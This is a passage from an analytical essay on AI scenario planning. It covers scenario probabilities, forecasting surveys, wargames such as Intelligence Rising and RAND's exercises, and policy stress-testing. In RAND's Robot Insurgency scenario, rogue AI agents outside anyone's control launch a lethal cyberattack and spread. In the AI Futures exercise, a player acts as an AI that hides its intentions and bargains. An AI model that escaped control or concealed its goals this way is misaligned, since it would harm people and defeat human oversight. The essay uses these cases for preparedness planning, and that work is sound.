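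If a labour ministry ranked these futures by capability, it would expect more disruption in the one where AI is more capable but does less of the work. It also needs a curve for adoption and another for how many affected workers lose their jobs rather than move to other tasks. Those curves would be harder to draw because there is no standard test to extrapolate from, but the ministry could start with surveys of how many firms use AI and what they use it for.

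## Deciding whether to give scenarios probabilities

A curve can show how fast AI improves on a path without showing how likely that path is. The British, OECD and Centre for Future Generations scenarios have no probabilities attached, and the three organisations give somewhat different reasons for leaving them out.

The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as "outside the scope" of its 2026 scenarios. It regards AI's future as deeply uncertain and says that neither more data nor calculation can resolve this kind of uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it. The OECD could not rule out any of the four paths it offers as a baseline. The International AI Safety Report (2026), which independent experts write for governments, includes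 the same four paths and calls them all plausible.

The OECD's reason is the weakest of these. A doctor who can't rule out a rare disease may still think it very unlikely and treat the patient accordingly. The Centre's reason is better, since a minister who sees "5 percent" beside a scenario may stop reading. The British argument is also reasonable, but the Government Office for Science doesn't follow it strictly. It says that AI in 2030 will "likely" work with more autonomy than today, and it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. Many developers compete in its Open Frontier scenario, so readers can infer that the office considers at least part of that scenario unlikely.

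### What readers do without probabilities

An official with one budget has to decide how much weight to give each scenario. If the writers give no probabilities, the official will supply some, perhaps without noticing. Some readers take the middle scenario as the forecast. Others treat all the scenarios as equally likely, which makes the odds of a slowdown depend on how many slowdown scenarios the writers included. Equal odds give a slowdown a 40 percent chance in the British set, where progress slows in two of the five scenarios, and a 50 percent chance in the OECD's set, where it stalls or slows in two of the four.

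Readers can also think a scenario is more likely because they can picture it easily. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did.

Climate research has the best-documented case of readers supplying their own odds. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and gave none of them a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that policymakers needed to know how likely the dangerous outcomes were, and would guess if the experts didn't tell them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend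 on human choices, and that scientists can't estimate the odds of those choices the way they estimate physical quantities.

In 2011, researchers published the next set of scenarios, four "representative concentration pathways", again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, was near the top of the range that earlier studies had projected for a world without climate policy. Many later studies and news reports nevertheless called it "business as usual", presenting an extreme case as the expected one. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), pointing out that RCP8.5 required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which had become less plausible as clean energy got cheaper.

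Other researchers defended the pathway. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues found in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that the pathway's total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of actual emissions, and argued that it remained useful for planning to mid-century. A high pathway is also useful for studying severe warming, which could result from lower emissions if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

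By then, researchers had been using RCP8.5 for ten years. A rough label such as "unlikely without a large return to coal" would not have satisfied Grübler and Nakicenovic, but it might have prevented much of the confusion. An AI takeoff scenario could be misread in the same way, because it is usually the most dramatic in its set and attracts the most attention.

### Which outcomes can have probabilities

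The probabilities of a set of outcomes have to add up to 100 percent only if exactly one of the outcomes must happen. "Rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" meet this condition, but "rain tomorrow" and "wind tomorrow" do not, because a day can have both or neither.

The five British scenarios are unsuitable for assigning probabilities. The Government Office for Science says that they are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will combine parts of several or move from one to another. They also leave out most possible futures, since they cover only five of the 15,625 combinations on the office's six scales. The probability that Augmented Growth, or any of the other four, will happen exactly as written is close to zero.

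Officials can still give probabilities to the three levels of AI capability behind the scenarios, because by 2030 progress will have slowed, continued or taken off. They can then ask which scenario would be the closest match at each level. Suppose an official gives continued progress a 50 percent chance. If progress does continue, the official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Augmented Growth is the closest match, a 40 percent chance that Transformation Economy is, and a 30 percent chance that the outcome is unlike either. The overall chances are then 15, 20 and 15 percent. Without the third option, the two written scenarios would have to share all 50 percent.

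The OECD's four paths are easier to adapt because they differ mainly in how fast AI improves. A planner could choose one measure, one date and three cut-off points. For example, progress might count as stalled if AI's 50 percent time horizon for software in June 2030 is below 25 hours, slowing from 25 to 300 hours, continuing from 300 to 3,000, and accelerating above that. Every possible result then belongs to exactly one class. A war or ban that made AI less capable than it is today would count as a stall. Rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau would fall into whichever class matched the time horizon in June 2030.

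Measurement is difficult because METR's current tests are unreliable above 16 hours. A planner could instead ask a panel of experts in 2030 to choose the path closest to what happened. Either way, the probability applies to a class of futures, not the story that illustrates it.

### Why detailed stories seem too likely

A detailed story is less likely than the broad outcome it illustrates. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. With 20 such steps, it is about 12 percent.

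People often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations.

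An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both is also a future with a suspension. But the analysts' typical estimate was 0.47 percent for both and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

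Scenario writers include such reasons deliberately, because a scenario without causes is of little use. So readers can't safely compare a month-by-month story such as *AI 2027* with a one-page sketch of slow progress by asking which feels more believable. They should reduce both to claims of similar breadth, such as "AI automates most AI research by 2030" and "AI still needs people for most AI research in 2030", and judge those.

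### Why long lists of steps seem too unlikely

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also produce a figure that is far too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver suggested odds of about 50 percent for each, which gives roughly 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. Whatever got him through the early stages also made him more likely to get through the rest, so the stages were not independent, as the multiplication assumes.

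Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people divide an event into many stages, give each a moderate probability, and arrive at a tiny total. They may forget that the event could happen by another route that skips some of the stages. They may also estimate the later stages without properly imagining that the earlier ones have succeeded, which would often make the later ones much more likely. If a single breakthrough with a 50 percent chance would bring about all ten steps, the chance of all ten is 50 percent. Someone who treated the steps as independent, with a 50 percent chance each, would get about 0.1 percent.

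The best-known case in AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 0.4 percent, using a demanding standard under which AI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones had been met.

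| Type of condition | What has to happen | Estimates | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Researchers find the right algorithms; AI learns jobs faster than people do; running costs fall far enough; good robots become cheap | 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% | 2.3% |
| Production | Industry builds enough chips and power stations | 46% | 46% |
| No serious disruption | Regulation, caution prompted by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression all fail to stop it | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 38% |

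Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that this method tends to give low answers, and they replied to both of Yudkowsky's objections. They said their conditions were general enough to cover many routes, though they firmly assumed that AI will run on ordinary silicon chips from very expensive factories. They also said they had adjusted the later estimates for a world in which the earlier conditions had been met. In that world, for example, they expected factories to expand much faster, but also thought governments would be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it.

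These replies address the crudest form of the mistake. The technology estimates are still open to question, because AI that could learn any job faster than a person might also help design cheaper chips and better robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that such AI would help quickly, partly because chips are approaching physical limits on energy use.

Their estimate for running costs also depends on how much computation the human brain performs, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 10¹⁵, at least 100,000 times less, was more likely than not to be enough. If Carlsmith is right, running costs may hardly be an obstacle. But raising the running-cost estimate from 16 to 90 percent lifts the combined probability only to about 2 percent. To reach 10 percent, the ten estimates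 would have to average about 79 percent, up from about 58 percent.

So if several estimates are too low for the same reason, the result can still be wrong after any one of them is corrected. A planner can check for this by estimating the broad outcome directly as well as step by step. If the two answers are 20 percent and 0.4 percent, at least one is badly mistaken, and the planner will usually learn more by looking for the cause than by averaging them.

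### What forecasters expect by 2030

Planners who don't trust their own odds can look at surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

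One question described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030.

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can shorten years of research to months or days.

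The survey asked which level of progress would best match the world in 2030, so the answers could add up to 100 percent even if none of the descriptions fitted exactly. On average, the experts gave 28 percent to slow progress and 23 percent to rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. The public gave rapid progress 26 percent, although it expected less progress than the experts did on most other questions.

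The "slow" scenario has no lower limit, so it includes a complete stall. One critic thought AI had less than one chance in a thousand of doing everything in the slow description by 2030, and worried that such an ambitious starting point would push all the answers upwards. The programming part no longer looks so ambitious after AI's rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index, though the index covers many kinds of freelance work besides programming.

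The wording of the question caused a bigger problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the 28 percent as the chance of slow progress. But in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each level in 2030. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance, and expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's correct answer to the question is then 21.5 percent, more than double the chance they give to rapid progress.

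At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can tell exactly what the averages mean. The institute corrected its wording and said the error had little effect on its main findings. It defended the question's design because it can check a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030 but can't objectively score an opinion about how fast AI has progressed. titotal accepted that checkable questions are useful and suggested asking for the plain probability as well.

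In a later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put similar scenarios to 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and 231 of its experts replied. The table gives the median answers.

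| Group | Slow: Karger and colleagues | Slow: LEAP | Rapid: Karger and colleagues | Rapid: LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI industry and policy | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 41% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

Every group in both surveys gave moderate progress a median probability of 45 to 55 percent. The LEAP experts expected faster progress, and Karger and colleagues suggest this may be because the samples differ or because LEAP's experts answered later. Different shares of economists can't fully explain the gap, since LEAP's economists also gave rapid progress twice the probability that economists in the other survey did. Individuals differ more than the groups do. The middle half of LEAP's experts gave rapid progress a probability of 10 to 30 percent.

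In April and May 2026 the panel answered questions about the longer term. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, up from 32 percent in 2025. Superforecasters, who had started out more sceptical, raised their expectations about twice as much as the experts.

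The median expert also gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance that AGI comes by 2039. Multiplying these probabilities by 80 percent gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Even the 2039 figure is far above the 0.4 percent that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for 2043, although the panel's definition leaves out physical work and lets AI cost up to five times as much as a person.

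Some of the panel's forecasts already look too cautious. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous math problems. AI has since helped to solve one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. In the spring of 2026 the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured a time horizon of just over 3 hours before the survey closed.

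Events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so a single surprise is weak evidence that a forecast was wrong. But experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI's test scores in the 2021 to 2023 experiment. A planner who uses these surveys has some reason to shift a little probability from slow progress to rapid progress, particularly for work that computers can check.

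### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Working through several scenarios might help people give better probabilities, but experiments have had mixed results. People are usually too sure of their estimates. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer, the answer fell outside the range more than 40 percent of the time. Paul Schoemaker (1993) reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* that scenarios could reduce this overconfidence. Business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities before and after working with several scenarios, and their ranges widened by about 50 percent on average.

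Imagining scenarios in detail can distort the probabilities people give them. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures for Canada and Japan could come about. Afterwards they rated most of those futures as more probable, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who had the better forecasting records, were the most affected because they could see how almost any of the stories might come true, and their forecasts became less accurate.

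Dividing an outcome into parts can make it seem more likely even without a story. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked one group to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 percent. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and its answers added up to 73 percent. If a scenario set describes three kinds of AI takeoff and one kind of stall, readers may give takeoff too much probability just because it has more entries.

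Schoemaker's and Tetlock's results are compatible. Imagining more futures can correct a range that is too narrow, but it can also make each future seem too likely. Planners can guard against the second problem by writing down their odds before they read the scenarios and making the odds add up to 100 percent afterwards. This doesn't show them which figures to cut, but whenever they raise one probability, they have to decide what has become less likely.

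Students and political experts may not behave like people who plan for a living. Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice and colleagues (2015) therefore ran field experiments with transport planners and other specialists, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Using several scenarios did not make the specialists more or less confident overall. They judged an investment more favorably after a scenario in which it was useful, and less favorably after one in which it was not. They also came to prefer more flexible investments.

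That preference is a benefit if the future is hard to predict. But the specialists' opinions also followed whichever scenario they had just used, so whoever chooses the scenarios can influence the decision. None of these experiments used scenarios about AI, which may affect readers more strongly because readers have so little experience to check them against.

### When a decision needs odds

Convergence Analysis points out that a strategy that works in every scenario can be chosen without assigning probabilities, but that most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so choosing between them requires judging which scenarios are more likely.

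Rough probabilities may be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government can spend £1 billion protecting AI data centres, which would prevent £20 billion of damage if AI progress is rapid and none otherwise. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of rapid progress is above 5 percent. Every group's median estimate in the two surveys is at least 10 percent, so the government doesn't need to decide which group is right. If the protection cost £3 billion, the threshold would be 15 percent, and the disagreement would matter a great deal.

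Changing a scenario's probability can also have little effect on a forecast. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected American growth in the late 2040s to be 2.0 percent a year after slow AI progress, 2.8 percent after moderate progress and 3.5 percent after rapid progress. Weighted by the economists' average probabilities, including 14 percent for rapid progress, these forecasts average about 2.6 percent. Doubling the probability of rapid progress raises that only to about 2.7 percent. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from how they thought highly capable AI would affect it, and much less from when they expected such AI, so a treasury that settled the probability of each scenario would still face most of that disagreement.

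Sarma and colleagues also note that officials who know an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters how their answers would differ under different policies. For example, officials considering a treaty on AI could ask for the chance of a serious incident by 2030 with the treaty and without it. If the answers were 12 and 20 percent, the officials could weigh the difference against the treaty's drawbacks and ask the forecasters what they thought the treaty would prevent.

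## Playing scenarios out with people

A forecaster who estimates how China would respond to an American policy has to imagine the decisions of both governments, and people do this badly. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research in which both experts and novices made poor predictions about conflicts when told to put themselves in the other side's place. Groups whose members played the opposing sides and interacted with one another predicted the real decisions much more accurately.

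Someone who writes a scenario alone has the same difficulty, because the writer must decide how every rival, regulator and voter reacts. In a role-play, a person plays each important actor and has a reason to speak up when events threaten that actor's interests. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to see whether their strategies would survive fast AI progress and international tension. According to *AGI × Animals Wargame*, moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside. Mass campaigns struggled because governments, fearing unrest while war threatened, cracked down on them. Campaigners who wrote a scenario about AI and farming could easily have left out the threat of war.

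Role-play is most useful when the outcome depends on several parties with conflicting aims and nobody knows all the options open to them. It would add little, for example, to an estimate of how much electricity a data centre will use.

### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented AI role-play grew out of an exercise that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. In the early free-form version, players could play presidents, company heads, generals or campaigners. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years, and players could attempt anything they thought realistic. To keep players from being too cautious, the organisers suggested that about one in ten of their actions be something they thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening.

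A facilitator decided the outcome of each action, sometimes using random numbers. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a mostly contented public living partly on a universal basic income, and press reports that somebody had built AGI. The sources for those reports had between 25 and 75 percent confidence that it was safe.

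The results depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about AI, so the designers wrote rules for the game's research. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the structured game, Intelligence Rising. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the actions at once. With only two policy actions per turn, a team has to leave some problems alone.

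Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which technologies a team needs before it can pursue the next. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, each team has a limited supply of skilled researchers and rolls one die for every unit of talent it puts into a project, so more talent improves the odds but does not guarantee success. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength, and uses these scores to decide whether the team's policy actions work.

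A full game takes four or five hours, and a reduced version takes about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the full game without success (*Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025).

Organisers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An interviewer trained in drawing out expert judgement asked the three senior facilitators what patterns recurred. Teams often made international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also conclude that racing to build advanced AI was destabilising in the game, and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe.

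The earlier games had similar results. In almost all of them, players put as many resources as they could into more advanced AI, even when they could not say what it would be good for and previous advances had caused trouble. They found it easier to cooperate on safety if they started early or if a serious accident had frightened everyone.

This pattern may be a warning about how governments and companies will behave, but the game itself could also produce it. A chart of undiscovered technologies encourages players to discover them, and the players won't have to live in the world that results. Players also felt overwhelmed as AI opened up more lines of research, and they picked one at random or took the first that seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues attributed this partly to the rules, but thought that real research managers might face the same problem if AI made research much faster.

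### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and concentrate on one government. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the United States will probably make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, so rehearsing some makes sense. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation. They usually play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, recommend a response, and then learn how the crisis has developed. Analysts then search the notes for judgements that divided the players and for abilities and plans the players wished the government had.

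Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of one such crisis. Players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI.

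Players often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulation, and they considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China. Those who most feared falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

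Much of the disagreement came from players meaning different things by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage saw little time to act and favoured aggressive measures that would bypass normal government procedures. Players with a different idea of AGI could read the same briefing and see no need to hurry. Officials could resolve some of this disagreement before a crisis by agreeing on what an AI system would have to do for them to treat it as an emergency.

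The players could not check whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the American company had really built AGI. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly and to decide in advance how it would work with AI companies.

The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world. In the first turn, players found that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. They wanted to mobilise forces near Taiwan if China had attacked, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They therefore looked for steps that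 would make sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also doubted that the government could shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything.

RAND has continued the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises on AI and biological threats, with 119 participants. The resulting proposals include better early warning of outbreaks, closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, and more intelligence work.

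### Giving the AI a player

In the RAND exercises, the rogue AI follows a script and never communicates. The AI Futures Project, which drew on its own tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, has a person play the AI and offers to run its exercise for other groups. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Each round lasts 30 minutes and covers a few months of the scenario, and the AI becomes more capable every round, including at training its successors. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's goals, which may or may not match what people want.

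A person playing the AI can respond to what the other players do by waiting, bargaining or hiding the AI's intentions, whereas a script would have to fix those moves beforehand. But Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would probably make better plans. A victory for the human side is therefore weak evidence that people could contain such a system. A defeat is somewhat more worrying because the human side lost to plans made by a person, though the organisers still decided how much power the AI had to carry them out.

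### Whether play can change the path

These exercises differ in how much of AI's development they leave open.

| Exercise | Fixed beforehand | Decided during play | Paths it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form role-play | Starting year and length of turns | Nearly everything, subject to the facilitator's judgement | Any in principle, though the designers assumed fairly fast progress |
| Intelligence Rising | Order of technologies and general pace of research | Research priorities, policies and dice rolls | Mostly fast, with delays from bad luck or agreements |
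| RAND's Day After AGI | Both stages of the crisis | Advice to the president | Only the one in the script |
| AI Futures exercise | AI's growing ability from round to round | The AI's goals and each player's decisions | Fast unless players manage to stop it, with very different endings |

Axios reports that AI in Intelligence Rising can take "wildly diverging paths". The paths differ in who leads, what players agree to and how the game ends, but they differ less in speed. Avin and colleagues sped up the timeline so that dramatic advances come soon enough for players to picture the politics of the time. Players can agree to slow AI development, but they are unlikely to experience a decade in which researchers try hard and make no progress.

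RAND's players cannot affect the path. In Two Moonshots, the American company announces its breakthrough however well they handle the first turn. Because every group faces the same events, the runs are easy to compare, but the exercise cannot show whether an early decision would have prevented the later crisis. In some sessions, RAND asks players afterwards what the government could have done beforehand, but the exercise doesn't test their answers.

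A fixed script also removes some of the reactions that make role-play worthwhile. Nobody plays China in Two Moonshots, so no one can respond to an American offer of cooperation. The exercise can reveal disagreements among American officials, but Intelligence Rising is better for exploring how a rival might exploit a policy.

None of these designs makes a gradual or stalled path likely. An organiser could change that by secretly drawing one of the OECD's four paths before play and revealing its progress year by year. Like real governments, players would have to decide whether a slow year meant a plateau or a pause before a jump. The game would probably need longer turns and people to play employers, unions and hospitals, since those organisations would strongly influence how a gradual path turned out.

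### What the results are evidence of

A single run can reveal a flaw in a plan or an option that nobody had thought of. Once one group notices that an attack by China and an attack by a rogue AI call for opposite responses, planners have to deal with the conflict, even if few other groups would have noticed it. It doesn't matter much for such discoveries whether the players were typical or the crisis was likely.

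How often something happens in a game is much less informative. Suppose players would reach an agreement with China in four runs out of ten. Six runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing no agreement, and a reader might then conclude that agreement was nearly impossible. Girven, writing for RAND in October 2025, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations, which will help with this problem.

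More runs will not help if the players resemble one another. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and one of the four sessions had only one player who was not. RAND chose many of the participants for their knowledge of AI policy. A real crisis meeting might include officials who had hardly thought about AI and who could misunderstand the briefing in ways that specialists would not. In Intelligence Rising, most players had some idea of what an American president can do, but many knew little about running a technology company or an AI laboratory, so their companies' moves may reflect how outsiders imagine such firms more than how the firms would act.

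The rules matter most. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 43 games are enough that a pattern across them is unlikely to be chance, but every game used a technology tree designed around a race to advanced AI. If players race in nearly all of them, that is evidence of how people behave in a race, but it doesn't show whether there will be one. In the AI Futures exercise, the rounds also follow the project's own forecast, and earlier exercises helped the project write *AI 2027*, so a session that unfolds much like that story does little to confirm it.

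The organisers accept much of this. Avin and colleagues admit that they assume fairly rapid progress, which they call "in no way certain", and say they tell players so after every game. They defend the choice by arguing that role-play works best for large and uncertain changes, that a dramatic game holds people's attention, and that decision-makers will need the practice if such changes come within decades. They also doubt that anyone could realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching exercise. Girven says RAND's goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues plan to judge which policies are best only after enough runs of the same scenario.

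These are good answers if the purpose is training. Pilots practise engine failures far more often than engines fail, and they don't treat the simulator as a forecast. But pilots have records of how rarely engines fail, and officials have no such records for AI. Someone who has spent an afternoon fighting off a rogue AI in a game may come away thinking it more likely, much as people in Carroll's experiment came to expect the election result they had imagined. A short warning at the end may not undo that. Organisers could ask players how likely they think the scenario is before and after the game, and run a session for the same group in which AI progress stalls or is gradual.

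## Testing policies against several scenarios

A role-play usually takes one group of players through one crisis. To find out whether a policy would also work in other situations, officials have to test it in every scenario they have. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a Convergence Analysis essay about AI disasters from which humanity might never recover, says all scenario planning methods share this comparison across scenarios.

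The procedure is called policy stress-testing:

1. List the policies under consideration, including leaving things as they are.
2. Ask how well each policy would achieve its aim in each scenario.
3. Where a policy fails, find out why.
4. Amend the policy and test it again in every scenario.

The Government Office for Science also tells officials to ask who would gain or lose in each scenario, and to look for actions that help in more than one. Suppose the British government plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI, with money from income tax. The programme might fare as follows in the office's five scenarios for 2030.

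| Scenario | What happens to the retraining programme |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It copes easily, because job losses are mostly among junior staff in a few sectors |
| Open Frontier | It needs more places, because job losses are considerable |
| Augmented Growth | It works well, because there are many new jobs to train people for |
| Transformation Economy | It fails, because the new jobs mostly need physical work or human contact, and income tax revenue falls |
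| Take-Off | It fails for similar reasons, although the economy is growing fast and owners of capital are getting richer |

The government could amend the programme to include training for care and construction work, and pay for it partly from taxes on capital. It could also add income support, since only half of the people who lose their jobs in the last two scenarios find new ones. The amended programme would cost more in Slow Burn, where few people need the additions, and officials can decide whether the protection is worth the extra cost.

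The office also suggests adding shocks to the scenarios, such as a policy that unexpectedly fails, a trend that stops, or an event nobody thought would happen. For example, officials who expect safety checks on new AI systems to work might ask what they would do if nobody could test such general systems across all their uses.

According to the office, departments across the British government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies. It also describes how the Department of Health and Social Care ran a test using the three scenarios with advanced AI from the 2026 set. The department extended each scenario into the future to put more strain on the health service. It looked at the effects on patients, staff, social care and equity, and at how much Britain would depend on foreign suppliers. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts to check whether the scenarios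 were believable and find out what they had missed.

The published account explains this method but doesn't name a policy that failed the test or changed because of it. According to a DHSC contract notice, the department paid the consultancy Frazer-Nash £50,000 for a project of the same name, which was meant to define two or three actions. Outsiders can't yet judge whether the exercise improved any decision.

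### When to concentrate on one path

When officials stress-test policies, they often find that no policy does best in every scenario. In this invented example, officials score three policies from 0 to 100 in three scenarios.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prepare only for takeoff | 50 | 45 | 60 | 30 |
| B: prepare only for gradual change | 80 | 75 | 5 | 55 |
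| C: prepare for both | 70 | 65 | 45 | 15 |

A policy's regret in a scenario is how many points it scores below the best policy for that scenario. If takeoff happens, A scores 60 and B scores 5, so B's regret is 55. C is not the best policy in any scenario, but it is never more than 15 points behind the best. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose C.

Other rules lead to different choices. B wins if the government wants the policy that comes first in the most scenarios. If it looks only at each policy's worst score, A and C tie at 45. None of these rules uses probabilities, so a takeoff counts the same whether its chance is 1 percent or 50 percent.

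If officials are willing to estimate the chance of takeoff, they can compare average scores instead. Suppose slow and continued progress are equally likely. B then has the best average if the chance of takeoff is below 20 percent, C has the best from 20 to about 57 percent, and A has the best above that. A simple formula gives the point at which it becomes worth switching to a policy that does better in a takeoff:

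*Threshold = points lost without takeoff / (points lost without takeoff + points gained with takeoff)*

Switching from B to C loses 10 points if there is no takeoff and gains 40 if there is one, so the threshold is 10/50, or 20 percent. Switching from C to A loses 20 points and gains 15, so the threshold is 20/35, or about 57 percent.

In the two surveys of experts, forecasters and the public described earlier, each group's median probability of rapid progress by 2030 was between 10 and 23 percent. If rapid progress meant the same as takeoff, the groups would disagree about whether to choose B or C, but none would come close to choosing A. The choice between B and C would also matter little on average near the threshold, since C is ahead by only 1.5 points at 23 percent.

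These results depend heavily on the scores.

| Change to the scores | C has the best average | Policy with the smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | From 20% to 57% | C |
| C scores 35 in a takeoff, not 45 | From 25% to 44% | C |
| C scores 20 in a takeoff, not 45 | Never; A overtakes B at 35% | A |
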